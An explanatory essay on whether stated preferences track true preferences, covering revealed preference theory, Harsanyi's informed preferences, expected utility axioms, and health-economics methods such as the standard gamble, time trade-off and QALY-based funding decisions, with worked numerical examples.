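# Whether stated preferences track what people really prefer, and what follows for machines that learn human values from reports

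## What are stated, revealed and true preferences?

A stated preference is what a person says they prefer when answering a question, rating options or making a hypothetical choice. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from a choice that has consequences for the chooser. The two often disagree. For example, people may say that relationships matter more to them than income, but still take the better-paid job over the more fulfilling one. This example comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), a study of large language models (programs that learn from very large bodies of text) as a source of information about what people want.

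*Welfare Polls* (Adler, 2006) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency has long relied on surveys in which citizens put a money value on benefits such as cleaner air or a lower risk of death, and how the Food and Drug Administration has used survey ratings of health states in its cost-benefit analyses. Developers of language models also use stated preferences, in the form of human feedback, to adjust their systems. Whether stated preferences track what people really prefer depends on which of several meanings of "really prefer" is intended.

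### One answer, one action, three readings

Suppose a doctor asks a healthy woman of sixty what she would want if she had advanced cancer. She says she would refuse chemotherapy that would make her ill for months and give her a small chance of living longer. Four years later she has advanced cancer, and she accepts that chemotherapy when her doctor offers it.

Perhaps her answer at sixty was wrong because she misjudged how she would respond, and she would have accepted the treatment at any time. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a review of research on advance decisions, cites evidence that older patients' choices about specific treatments do not always reflect their underlying values, and that people have trouble predicting their own responses.

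Her action may have been a mistake, made because she was frightened, overestimated the chance of benefit, or took the offer of treatment for a recommendation. If so, the calm answer she gave at sixty is the better guide to what she wants, and her doctor would serve her badly by looking only at what she did.

Her preference may also have changed. Earlier reviews found that the wishes of seriously ill patients were stable, but they drew on studies that had questioned patients only twice, a short time apart. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, a systematic review, reports that newer studies with more interviews over longer periods find changes in goals and preferences. Some wishes seem to change more than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* asked frail older people to rate the importance of six aims at the start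 of the study and again after 12 and 24 weeks. At least 80% of participants gave stable ratings for each of five aims, including comfort and independence, but only 61% (33 of 54 people) did so for "to extend life".

Those figures fit the third reading but don't prove it. The ratings may have changed because people were never sure of them. More participants answered "don't know" about extending life (8%) than about any other aim. More than one reading can also be true at once. In psychology, projection bias is the tendency to assume that one's present preferences will last through changes in health and mood. A woman with this bias can correctly report what she prefers at sixty and still mispredict what she will prefer at sixty-four.

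### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to someone, unlike the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, unlike liking or wanting something, which requires no comparison.

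A utility is a number assigned to an outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Nineteenth-century economists used the word to mean an amount of pleasure, which they took to be the motive of choice. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure such amounts, and that economists should settle for rankings. After him, economists gave tea a higher utility because a person preferred it, whereas earlier economists had explained the preference by the utility. If only the ranking of tea, coffee and cocoa matters, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent it as well as 100, 7 and 0.

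### What a choice can reveal

In 1938, the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference through choice alone, with no mention of mental states. In the simplest version of the method, if a person picks X from a set of options that also contains Y, then X is at least as good as Y for that person. The method also requires choices to be consistent. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who picks X when Y is available should never pick Y over X from another set containing both.

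Most economists never accepted that preferences are just patterns of choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but inferring preferences from choices became a standard method. The method is appealing because people give something up when they make a choice, which they usually don't do when they answer a survey.

An observer can infer a preference from a choice only by knowing or assuming what the chooser believed and noticed. Suppose a guest at a friend's house chooses to stay for tea rather than go home. At the next visit, the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the guest leaves at once. These choices formally violate the weak axiom, because the guest chose tea over going home and then going home over tea. Yet few people would call the guest inconsistent, because the guest learned something about the friend from the second offer. An observer who records only the options and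 the choice misses this.

*How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) collects many real cases from retirement saving. Some American workers put all their retirement savings into their employer's shares. They may be unusually willing to take risks, or they may be cautious and wrongly believe the shares are safe. In surveys, workers on average rate their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. A low savings rate is just as ambiguous. The saver may care little about the future and correctly foresee the medical bills of old age, or care a great deal and underestimate them.

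Inattention and delay also make choices a less reliable guide to preferences. At four companies that changed the default in their savings plans, between 25% and 43% of employees had enrolled six months after being hired when they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% when the company enrolled them unless they opted out. If enrolment revealed a settled preference for saving, changing the default should have had little effect on enrolment rates.

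Even an attentive person with correct beliefs can reveal two opposed preferences. Suppose someone gives every future cost and benefit half the weight of a present one. An investment costs 4 units of utility and returns 6 one period later. Seen from well in advance, both lie in the future, and the investment is worth −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1, so she plans to make it. When the day comes the cost is present and only the benefit is halved: −4 + ½ × 6 = −1. She backs out. Nothing about her has changed except the date, and her choices alone cannot settle whether the plan or the retreat deserves more respect. (The cancer patient moved the other way, from refusing a burden in advance to accepting it on the day, so this kind of impatience would not explain her.)

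For these reasons Abdel Haq and colleagues deny that choices are automatically better evidence than statements. They add the example of economists inferring how much workers value their lives from the higher wages paid for dangerous jobs. This inference relies on an unrepresentative group of people and assumes that they can weigh small changes in the risk of death, which people do poorly.

People also have preferences that no choice could reveal. A person may prefer winning one lottery prize to winning another, or one version of Paradise to another, without ever being able to choose between them. The practical way to learn about such preferences is to ask. A strict follower of Samuelson can still treat the answer as behaviour, to be explained like any other. Others treat it as a report from someone with special access to their own mind, which makes it stronger evidence, though still fallible.

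### Three meanings of "true preference"

In one sense, a person's true preference is the disposition behind her choices, such as whatever in her would lead her to take the chemotherapy if a doctor offered it. Abdel Haq and colleagues use a model that fits this sense, in which each person has fixed preferences over possible lives, and each stated choice depends on those preferences and on chance. Under such a model, a single answer may mislead, but many answers together recover the preference if the errors cancel out. Averaging does not remove errors that most people share, such as the average worker's misjudgement of the employer's shares.

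In a second sense, a person's true preferences are what she would choose if she were informed and free of error, rather than what she would in fact do. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi distinguishes a person's actual preferences, which her choices and words indicate, from her informed preferences, which she would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and wants drug B because he believes it is the best treatment. In fact, B is useless against pneumonia and drug A would work. Ron's words and his choice both indicate a preference for B, but his informed preference is for A.

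Harsanyi requires more than full information. An addict may know every relevant fact, decide after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and still take it when the urge comes. Harsanyi counts the considered decision as the real preference, at least if the addict acts on it, for example by seeking medical help. He also excludes preferences he calls spurious, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands many times a day, or a taste someone pretends to have because it is fashionable.

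Beshears and colleagues make a closely related distinction, using the term "normative preferences" for those that represent a person's actual interests. They treat behaviour as the result of these preferences combined with analytic errors, impulses, inattention, passivity and misinformation. One way they identify normative preferences is to look at how people behave once they have had time to learn. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, which suggests that the early fees were mistakes and that the holders did not want to pay extra to be late. Beshears and colleagues also give some weight to self-reports. About 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for a day or more in the previous year without managing to give up.

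Nobody can observe informed preferences. Harsanyi himself calls them theoretical constructs, and it is hard to work out from Ron's present wishes and circumstances everything he would want after perfect reflection. Philosophers and psychologists also dispute whether there is always one definite thing he would want. Still, this second sense is the most useful meaning of "true preference" when the term is unqualified, since it allows both the statement and the choice to be wrong.

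The third sense is what is good for the person. This can differ from even a fully informed preference, because people want things for others and for causes. A woman who gives up her holidays to nurse a sick neighbour may know exactly what she is doing and want to do it, even though it isn't the best thing for her. What counts as good for a person also depends on one's theory of welfare. Harsanyi recalls that Freud, in his very painful final illness, refused strong painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. That choice was good for Freud if welfare is the satisfaction of informed wishes, but not if it is a pleasant state of mind.

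Adler's requirements for surveys about well-being show how much it matters which sense of "preference" is meant. Respondents must, among other things, have enough information, make an effort, understand the question, reply truthfully and answer on the basis of their own interests. A respondent who says she would accept pain to spare her family expense fails the last requirement, though she may be reporting her informed preference accurately. Adler nonetheless defends such surveys against economists who would rely on behaviour alone.

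A stated preference can track one of these things and miss another. Ron's request for drug B is an excellent predictor of what he will swallow but a poor guide to his informed preference. The smoker who says he wants to quit may be right about his informed preference and his own good, but his words are a bad predictor of how much he will smoke tomorrow. Researchers who test stated preferences therefore have to specify what they are testing them against. A researcher who compares patients' answers with their later choices measures how well the answers predict the choices. If the two differ, as they did for the cancer patient, the comparison does not show whether the answer or the choice was mistaken.

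### When preferences can be written as expected utilities

Rankings are enough for choices between guaranteed outcomes, but medical treatments, jobs and investments are gambles, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If full recovery has utility 1 and lasting pain has utility 0.4, an operation with a 70% chance of recovery and a 30% chance of lasting pain has expected utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. Someone who fits the theory prefers the operation to any guaranteed outcome with a utility below 0.82.

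John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when a person's preferences can take this form. Wakker, Timmermans and colleagues (1998), in *The Status of Preference Axioms in Expected Utility*, state the theorem as an equivalence. There are utilities such that the person ranks all gambles by expected utility if, and only if, the person's preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. A diner meets the condition for soup and salad if she can rank them or call it a tie, and fails it if she simply cannot compare them.
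- Transitivity: if the person finds one gamble at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa prefers tea to cocoa.
- Continuity: if one outcome is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. A man who prefers a concert to an evening at home, and an evening at home to a car crash, will drive to the concert if a crash is unlikely enough, will stay at home if it is likely enough, and is indifferent at some chance in between.
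- Independence: if two gambles share a part, that part makes no difference to which is better. A commuter who prefers the train to the bus also prefers "heads I take the train, tails I walk" to "heads I take the bus, tails I walk", whatever she thinks of walking.

The best-known argument for transitivity concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each exchange she likes. A dealer takes her from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can begin again. The argument works only if she will always pay something for the next exchange, however much she has already lost, and a sensible collector might stop. People do break the four conditions, sometimes by mistake and sometimes for reasons they would defend.

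A set of utilities can reproduce all of a person's preferences over gambles as expected utilities if and only if the person meets all four conditions. The utilities are then a compact description of those preferences. They also carry more information than a ranking because the differences between them have meaning, as differences in temperature do, although the zero point and the size of the unit are matters of convention.

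The theorem does not require preferences to be informed or good for the person who has them. Ron could meet every condition while insisting on the wrong drug. The conditions also do not determine what the utilities should be, so two patients can satisfy them and put very different values on a year of life in pain. Wakker and colleagues compare the axioms to the grammar of a language, which does not determine the content. In their account, a person's answers to questions about gambles supply that content.

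## How does a questionnaire turn answers into utilities?

Health economists work out a person's utilities by asking about gambles or by using methods that involve no risk. The examples below illustrate the four main methods with one health state, ten years of using a wheelchair followed by death. Interviewers often use life in a wheelchair as a practice question because, as Stalmeier (2026) notes in an online survey of Dutch adults, people can easily imagine it and typically don't consider it worse than being dead. The answers come from an invented respondent, Anna.

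By convention, health economists set the utility of being dead at 0 and that of full health at 1. States that people consider worse than death get negative numbers.

### Standard gamble

The interviewer asks Anna to choose between living for ten years in a wheelchair and taking a treatment that gives her ten years in full health with probability p and otherwise kills her. The interviewer varies p until Anna has no preference between the two. Interviewers usually narrow down this value of p through a series of choices, because people answer choices more consistently than requests to name a number. The survey in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities* (van Osch, Wakker and colleagues, 2004) defined treatment failure as death within a week and set the number of years to each respondent's remaining life expectancy in Dutch life tables.

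Suppose Anna refuses the treatment when it works 80% of the time, accepts it at 95%, and is indifferent at 90%. If her choices fit expected utility theory, the two options have the same expected utility at 90%, so the utility of the wheelchair is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90. In general, the utility of the state equals p, the probability of success at which the person is indifferent. The ten years drop out of the calculation because they are the same in both options.

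The standard gamble applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory directly. Wakker and Stiggelbout write in *Explaining Distortions in Utility Elicitation through the Rank-dependent Model for Risky Choices* that this is why it became the "gold standard" of utility measurement, but they argue that it overestimates the utilities of impaired health.

### Time trade-off

The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. In Stalmeier's version, respondents first choose between ten years in a wheelchair and ten years in full health. The survey then reduces the healthy years one at a time, until the choice is between ten years in a wheelchair and immediate death. The utility is the number of healthy years at which the respondent switches to the wheelchair, divided by ten.

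If Anna finds seven healthy years exactly as good as ten years in a wheelchair, then 10 × u = 7 × 1, and u, the utility of a year in a wheelchair, is 0.7. This calculation is correct only if she values a year equally whether it comes soon or late. It also requires a single point at which her preference switches from one option to the other. Of 2,242 people who answered the wheelchair question, 283 switched back and forth, so Stalmeier could not assign them a clear score. People who refuse to give up any time get a score of 1, however bad the state is.

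### Rating scale

With a rating scale, the respondent marks a point on a line from 0 to 100, without having to sacrifice anything. Often 0 is "the worst health you can imagine" and 100 is "the best health you can imagine". Anna rates life in a wheelchair at 60.

This isn't yet a utility of 0.60, because the worst health she can imagine may be better or worse than being dead. The researcher also has to ask where she would put being dead. If she puts it at 10, the wheelchair is 50 points above being dead and full health is 90 points above it, so the rescaled value is 50/90, or about 0.56. Even then, a difference of ten points need not mean the same amount of value everywhere on the line. Economists generally prefer methods based on choices for this reason, and because a rating doesn't show what the respondent would give up.

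### Discrete choice experiment

In a discrete choice experiment, researchers show many respondents pairs of hypothetical lives, such as ten years in a wheelchair and eight years in full health, and record which one each picks. They don't look for one person's point of indifference. Most surveys vary several features at once, including pain, mobility and length of life.

The researchers then fit a logit model, a formula that links the value of each option to how often people choose it. If V is the total value of a life, the probability that a respondent chooses life A over life B is

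P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)).

When the two values are equal, the probability of choosing A is one half, and it approaches 1 as A becomes much better than B. The fitting procedure finds the values that best match the choices people made. Suppose it gives a year of full health the value 0.5 and a year in a wheelchair the value 0.35. The utility of life in a wheelchair is then 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. Eight healthy years have a total value of 4 and ten years in a wheelchair have a total value of 3.5, so the model predicts that 62% of respondents will choose the healthy life. With seven healthy years, both lives have a total value of 3.5 and the model predicts an even split.

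If respondents had paid less attention, their choices would be closer to random and both fitted values would shrink, but their ratio could stay the same. The pairs must include different lengths of life, or death itself, for researchers to place health states on the scale from dead to full health. Without them, researchers can only compare the states with each other. The simple model also produces one set of utilities for the whole group, treating disagreement between people as if it were random variation in one person's answers.

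### How far apart the methods are

Anna's utility for the wheelchair is 0.90 by the standard gamble, 0.70 by the time trade-off and 0.56 by the rating scale. Her answers are invented, but real respondents also give higher utilities in the standard gamble than in the time trade-off. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, asked students in Rotterdam to value the same three health states by both methods. The students imagined that they had lived in perfect health until 50 and then caught a disease that would last for their remaining 20 years. The analysis excludes two of the 99 students because they refused to trade any years of life.

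| Health state | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight problems with walking and usual activities | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.085 |
| Moderate problems with walking, slight problems with usual activities, slight pain | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.101 |
| Moderate problems with walking and usual activities, slight problems with self-care, severe pain | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.128 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the largest was for the worst state. The same students answered both kinds of question, so differences between groups can't explain the result.

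### Why one person gives different answers

Economists traditionally explained the gap by noting that most people value the next few years more than distant ones. In the time trade-off, Anna gives up the last three of her ten years, which are the ones she values least. If each year is worth 5% less to her than the year before, the first seven years contain 75% of the value of all ten. The true utility of the wheelchair is then 0.75, and the time trade-off result of 0.70 is too low. The standard gamble avoids this problem because both options last equally long.

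Bleichrodt (2002) points out in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard gamble utilities* that this would be the only possible reason for the gap if people followed expected utility theory. But people don't follow the theory closely. An answer to a standard gamble reflects both how bad the respondent thinks the wheelchair is and how she feels about gambling with her life. Some economists conclude that there are two kinds of utility, one for certain outcomes and one for gambles. Bleichrodt instead uses a single utility and explains the reluctance to gamble by how people treat probabilities and losses.

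People tend to give too much weight to probabilities below about 0.35 and too little to those above it. If a 90% chance of full health feels more like a 71% chance to Anna, she will accept the treatment only when its chance of success is very high. The calculation uses the stated 90% as if she had taken it at face value, so it overestimates the utility of the wheelchair. The time trade-off avoids this error because it involves no probabilities.

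Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, raises the utilities that both methods produce. It depends on a reference point, the situation from which a person counts gains and losses. Both questions usually begin with Anna in the wheelchair. In the time trade-off, she gains health and loses years. In the standard gamble, she may gain health or lose her life. If the loss counts for more, she will give up fewer years and accept a lower risk of death, so both answers will overstate how good she thinks life in the wheelchair is. The error should reverse if the interviewer starts with seven years in full health and asks how many years in a wheelchair would be equally good. Anna then loses health and gains years, so loss aversion lowers the utility.

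People also pay more attention to the unit they have to answer in, an effect psychologists call scale compatibility. A respondent who has to name a number of years concentrates on years and gives up fewer of them. In the standard gamble, she concentrates on probabilities, but she could be concentrating on the chance of either full health or death, so the direction of the error is unclear.

Anna's expected length of life may be another reference point. An offer of ten years looks like a large loss if she expects to live for 40 more, but if she expects only five, years six to ten are a bonus that she may give up more easily. One participant in the survey by van Osch and colleagues could not answer some questions properly because both grandparents were alive and well at 90, and the 76 years on offer seemed far too short. Lipman and colleagues found no association between students' own life expectancy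 and their utilities, perhaps because they told every student to imagine the same expected lifespan.

Answers also seem to depend on whether one of the options is certain. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, put several kinds of gamble to economics students in Murcia. For 24 years in one moderately bad health state, the median answer to the standard gamble, which has a certain option, was 0.68. The students also compared two risky options. One gave a 35% chance of the health state and the other a chance r of full health, with death as the alternative in both. Under expected utility theory, the utility of the state is r divided by 0.35. The median r was 0.17, which gives a utility of about 0.49. Both questions covered the same health state and involved a risk of death, but the utility was almost 0.2 lower when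 neither option was certain.

The same students' answers to the standard gamble also changed with the number of years, although the years should drop out of the calculation. The median rose from 0.58 for 13 years to 0.72 for 38 years.

### Correcting the answers

In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed a way to remove two of these errors from answers respondents have already given. Their method uses prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people weigh probabilities, gains and losses.

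Let u be the utility of the wheelchair, and let the wheelchair be Anna's reference point. If the treatment works, she gains 1 − u. If it kills her, she loses u. Expected utility theory gives these two changes the weights p and 1 − p. Prospect theory replaces p with a weight for gains, w+(p), and 1 − p with a weight for losses, w−(1 − p). It also multiplies the loss by L, the strength of loss aversion. At the point of indifference, the possible gain and the possible loss balance:

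w+(p) × (1 − u) = L × w−(1 − p) × u.

Solving for u gives

u = w+(p) / (w+(p) + L × w−(1 − p)).

The weights come from a formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g). They estimated g at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and L at 2.25. For Anna's answer of 0.90, w+(0.90) is 0.712 and w−(0.10) is 0.170, so the corrected utility is 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170) = 0.65.

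Either error alone would have a smaller effect. Correcting only for the weighting of probabilities lowers the result from 0.90 to 0.81, and correcting only for loss aversion lowers it to 0.80. Correcting for both changes an answer of 0.99 to 0.91 and an answer of 0.50 to 0.29.

The result depends heavily on the reference point, which nobody observes. Van Osch and colleagues consider two alternatives to the wheelchair. If Anna compares every outcome with immediate death, both full health and the wheelchair are gains, and her 0.90 becomes 0.71. If she compares every outcome with full health, the others are losses, and it becomes 0.83. They favour the wheelchair because the question keeps it fixed while the probabilities change, and because their instructions asked respondents to imagine it as their present condition.

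The result also depends on whose loss aversion goes into the formula. Tversky and Kahneman's figures are medians from choices about money. Lipman and colleagues measured each student's loss aversion over years of life. The median was 2, close to the 1992 figure, but the middle half of the students ranged from 1.00 to 3.52. With the 1992 probability weights, this range alone would put Anna's corrected utility between 0.54 and 0.81. A correction based on medians may work reasonably well for a group's average but be badly wrong for one person.

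### Does the correction work?

The usual test of a correction is whether different methods agree after it is applied. In an experiment by Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, the correction removed the difference between the standard gamble and a related method in which people name a guaranteed outcome that is as good as a given gamble. Lipman and colleagues corrected both the standard gamble and the time trade-off, using each student's own probability weights, loss aversion and valuation of time. This reduced the differences between the two methods to 0.014 to 0.039, and they were no longer statistically significant.

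The Murcia experiment was less favourable. Bleichrodt and colleagues compared five methods in pairs, which gives ten comparisons for each health state and length of life. Four to seven of the ten differences remained significant with the 1992 figures, and one to four with figures fitted to the students' own answers. Prospect theory did better than the alternatives they tested, but no theory explained all the answers.

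Agreement is also weak evidence that the corrected utilities are right. The corrected utilities in Rotterdam were very low. For slight problems with walking and usual activities, both methods gave about 0.5 after correction, which implies that a student should be willing to give up half of a 20-year life to be rid of them. The Dutch national survey had put the same state at 0.876. Young and healthy students may have judged the state harshly, and Lipman and colleagues call for more research on the low values. Also, 29 of the 97 students gave at least one state a lower utility than another that was no better in any respect and worse in some. Many of the original answers therefore contained errors that no formula for loss aversion would remove.

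Researchers also disagree about whether the time trade-off needs correcting. Bleichrodt suggested that its errors might roughly cancel out, because people's lower valuation of distant years pushes the result down while loss aversion and scale compatibility push it up. This would explain why some studies had found that the time trade-off matched people's preferences better than the standard gamble did. But when van Osch and colleagues adjusted the answers of 43 people for the lower value of distant years, the utilities barely changed, so the downward error was too small to offset the upward ones. They concluded that time trade-off results are too high and standard gamble results much too high. In Rotterdam, adjusting for how the students valued time even lowered the time trade-off results. This supports van Osch and colleagues, but it depends on the assumption that the students judged gains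 and losses relative to the impaired state.

### What the correction assumes

The correction treats expected utility as the right standard and departures from it as errors. Bleichrodt argues that a health service should use expected utility to decide which treatment to offer, because he considers it the best available theory of what ought to be done. But to find out what people value, researchers need a theory of how people actually think, including their biases, so he argues that they should interpret the answers with prospect theory.

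Anna might not accept this correction. Suppose a surgeon offers her an operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. The operation's expected utility is 0.80 and her corrected utility for the wheelchair is 0.65, so the recommendation is to operate. But she said she would refuse any treatment with less than a 90% chance of success. If she refused because a 20% risk felt larger than it was, the corrected utility may be closer to her informed preference in Harsanyi's sense. If she understands the risk and still thinks the chance of full health doesn't justify it, the correction overrides a preference she holds knowingly.

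The formula can't distinguish between these cases, because it is the same for everyone who answers 0.90, but talking to her might. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed using corrected utilities when people can't deal with the biases themselves in interactive sessions. Lipman and colleagues use the correction to explain why two methods disagree. They don't claim that expected utility is the right standard, and they avoid the question of whether loss aversion is irrational.

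### From utilities to spending decisions

Health economists combine utilities with length of life in the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in any other state counts as that state's utility. Ten years in a wheelchair are worth 7 QALYs if the utility is 0.7.

Because a health service can't ask every patient a time trade-off question about every condition, researchers ask members of the public to value a selection of health states from a standard questionnaire. One common questionnaire, the EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five levels of severity for each, which gives 3,125 possible states. Researchers then fit a statistical model to the public's answers to estimate a utility for every state, and the resulting list is called a value set or tariff. Patients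 in a clinical trial only tick the boxes that describe their health, and the researchers look up the utility.

Analysts then divide the extra cost of a treatment by the QALYs it adds. *Decisions About Health* (Lipman, 2020) explains that policymakers often compare this cost per QALY with a threshold for public funding. One of its examples is a treatment that costs almost €2 million per patient for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that paralyses infants. At a threshold of, say, €80,000 per QALY, the treatment would have to add about 25 QALYs to justify that price. Infants can't answer valuation questions, so the utilities have to come from other people.

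The choice of questionnaire can decide whether a treatment gets funding. Suppose a €60,000 treatment gives ten years of full health to someone who would otherwise have spent them in a wheelchair. With Anna's time trade-off utility of 0.70, the treatment adds 3 QALYs at €20,000 each. With her standard gamble utility of 0.90, it adds only 1 QALY, for €60,000. A health service with a threshold of €30,000 per QALY would fund the treatment if it used the time trade-off but not if it used the standard gamble.

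The effect reverses for treatments that prolong life. Suppose another treatment costs €240,000 and gives ten extra years of life in a wheelchair. Under the standard gamble, those years are worth 9 QALYs, so the treatment costs about €27,000 per QALY, which is below the threshold. Under the time trade-off, they are worth 7 QALYs, so it costs about €34,000 per QALY, which is above the threshold. Overestimating the utility of impaired health therefore favours treatments that keep people alive in poor health over treatments that improve their health.

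Health economics is a precedent for acting on reported values. Officials use people's answers about hypothetical lives to help allocate money among patients, even though researchers still dispute how to interpret those answers. An agency can make its decisions more consistent by requiring the same method and value set for every treatment. This stops companies from picking whichever questionnaire favours their product, but it can't correct an error in the required method.

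## Do people choose as their stated utilities predict?

A set of utilities implies many predictions about choices. If a woman gives one health state a utility of 0.6 and another 0.8, she should find 18 years in the worse state as good as 13.5 years in the better one, because 18 × 0.6 and 13.5 × 0.8 both equal 10.8. Researchers can check this by asking her to compare those two lives. They can also compare people's answers with the choices those people make when a doctor offers them a real treatment.

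### Choices built from people's own answers

Spencer, Tomeny and colleagues (2018) used further questions in *Do time trade-off values fully capture attitudes*, which analysed an online survey of 1,339 people in the UK aged 18 to 70. Each respondent valued four health states with time trade-offs, which compare 20 years in the state with a shorter time in full health. Some respondents valued mild states and others moderate ones.

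A computer program then turned each person's answers into six pairs of lives. It chose 17, 18 or 19 years for the state with the lower utility and calculated how many years in the other state should be equally good. The woman with utilities of 0.6 and 0.8 might have to choose between 18 years in the state she rated 0.6 and 13.5 years in the state she rated 0.8. The calculation assumes that a person would give up the same share of a long life as of a short one for better health, but it allows people to value distant years less than near ones.

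If the utilities capture everything respondents care about in these lives, nothing else about the respondents should predict which of the two lives they pick. To test this, Spencer and colleagues used respondents' agreement with four statements about length and quality of life, which they had rated before valuing any health states. One statement was that they would always prefer good quality of life to a long life in poor health, and 80% agreed. The researchers combined the four ratings into a scale that gives the highest scores to people who put quality first.

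As expected, attitudes affected the utilities. Respondents who scored one standard deviation higher on putting quality first gave utilities 0.069 lower on average, equivalent to giving up about 1.4 more of the 20 years. But in the later choices, people who put quality first were also more likely to choose the shorter life in better health, even though the program had already used their own answers to set its length.

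Spencer and colleagues suggest that people give up too few years in the time trade-off to reflect their attitudes fully, and that choices between two states of ill health reflect more of those attitudes. They think comparing two states directly may draw more attention to quality of life. They also point out that most treatments move patients from one imperfect state to another, so these choices are closer to the decisions a health service has to make.

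### How large the effect is

The researchers analysed the choices with a logit model, which models the log-odds of choosing a life, meaning the logarithm of the probability of choosing it divided by the probability of not choosing it. The coefficient for the combination of attitudes and years was −0.0378, so each standard deviation towards quality lowers the log-odds of choosing a life by 0.0378 for every year it is longer than the alternative. If one life is 4.5 years longer, as in the example, each standard deviation lowers the log-odds of choosing it by 0.17, which reduces an even chance of choosing it to 46%.

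Spencer and colleagues interpret the coefficient as 0.038 years, or two weeks of extra life. This doesn't follow from their model, because the coefficient is a change in log-odds, not a length of time. Converting it into time requires knowing how much an extra year raises the log-odds, which in the model depends on age, sex and the severity of the health states. For a woman of 45 who valued mild states and has average attitudes, each extra year adds about 0.13. If her attitude shifted one standard deviation towards quality of life, the longer life would need almost two more years to remain as attractive to her. (This leaves out a separate coefficient for attitudes that was not statistically significant.) If she had valued moderate states, the same shift would cancel the appeal of extra years, and no number of them would compensate.

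The layout of the questions makes the choices harder to interpret. The researchers fixed in advance which state appeared on the left, and in every mild pair it was the state with the higher average utility. When the two lives are equally long, the model predicts that the same woman picks the life on the left 73% of the time. She may prefer the better state or favour the option on the left. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is unlikely to explain the effect of attitudes.

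The second set of choices was as hypothetical as the first, since neither affected how long anyone lived. The study shows that two kinds of stated preference disagree, but it can't show which is closer to what people would do.

### What random error would do

The same result could appear even if the time trade-off left nothing out, because people misread questions, click too quickly and round their answers. Most answers in this survey were whole numbers of years out of 20, so most of the utilities were multiples of 0.05.

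Suppose Ruth puts quality of life first and Joan puts length first, but both give the worse of two health states a utility of 0.6 and the better one 0.8. Most people with Ruth's attitudes give the worse state about 0.5, and most people with Joan's give it about 0.7. Ruth's 0.6 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and the reverse is true for Joan. If the best estimates are 0.55 for Ruth and 0.65 for Joan, then 18 years in the worse state are worth 9.9 healthy years to Ruth and 11.7 to Joan, while 13.5 years in the better state are worth 10.8 to both. So Ruth chooses the shorter life and Joan the longer one.

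To show this in general, let u be a person's true utility for the worse state and y = u + e her answer, where e is a random error that averages zero. For simplicity, suppose that her answer for the better state, U, is exact. The program offers her X years in the worse state or (y/U) × X years in the better one. The longer life is worth more than the shorter one by

Xu − (y/U) × X × U = X(u − y) = −Xe.

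Her choice therefore depends only on the error. Now suppose that the true utility depends partly on her attitude score z, so that u = a + bz + v. Here b is negative, because people who put quality first give lower utilities, and v stands for all other differences between people. If v and e are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate of u for someone with answer y and attitude z is

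λy + (1 − λ)(a + bz), where λ = var(v) / (var(v) + var(e)).

On average, the longer life is then worth more than the shorter one by

X(1 − λ)(a + bz − y).

Among people who gave the same answer, this difference falls as z rises, so those who put quality first lean towards the shorter life. The effect of attitudes disappears only if the answers contain no error (λ = 1).

The argument applies to the survey because the logit model controls for the difference in years, which comes from the answers, and so compares people who gave similar answers. Attitudes can also have a larger effect when two health states are far apart. Those pairs tend to have the largest differences in years, so the effect of the error can show up in the combination of attitudes and years.

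Spencer and colleagues also ran a parallel study in which they constructed the pairs assuming only transitivity. Its results suggested that failures of their other assumptions were not the main cause of the effect. The study doesn't rule out random error, which would affect those pairs too.

The time trade-off may still be systematically biased. In *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach*, Attema, Krol and colleagues (2017) asked a representative sample of Dutch adults what they would sacrifice for a higher income. In the standard QALY model, nine years in full health are worth the same as ten years at 90% of full health, so people should be as willing to give up years as quality. The respondents were more willing to give up quality. If people are especially reluctant to lose years, time trade-off utilities would be too high, as van Osch and colleagues had concluded they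 were.

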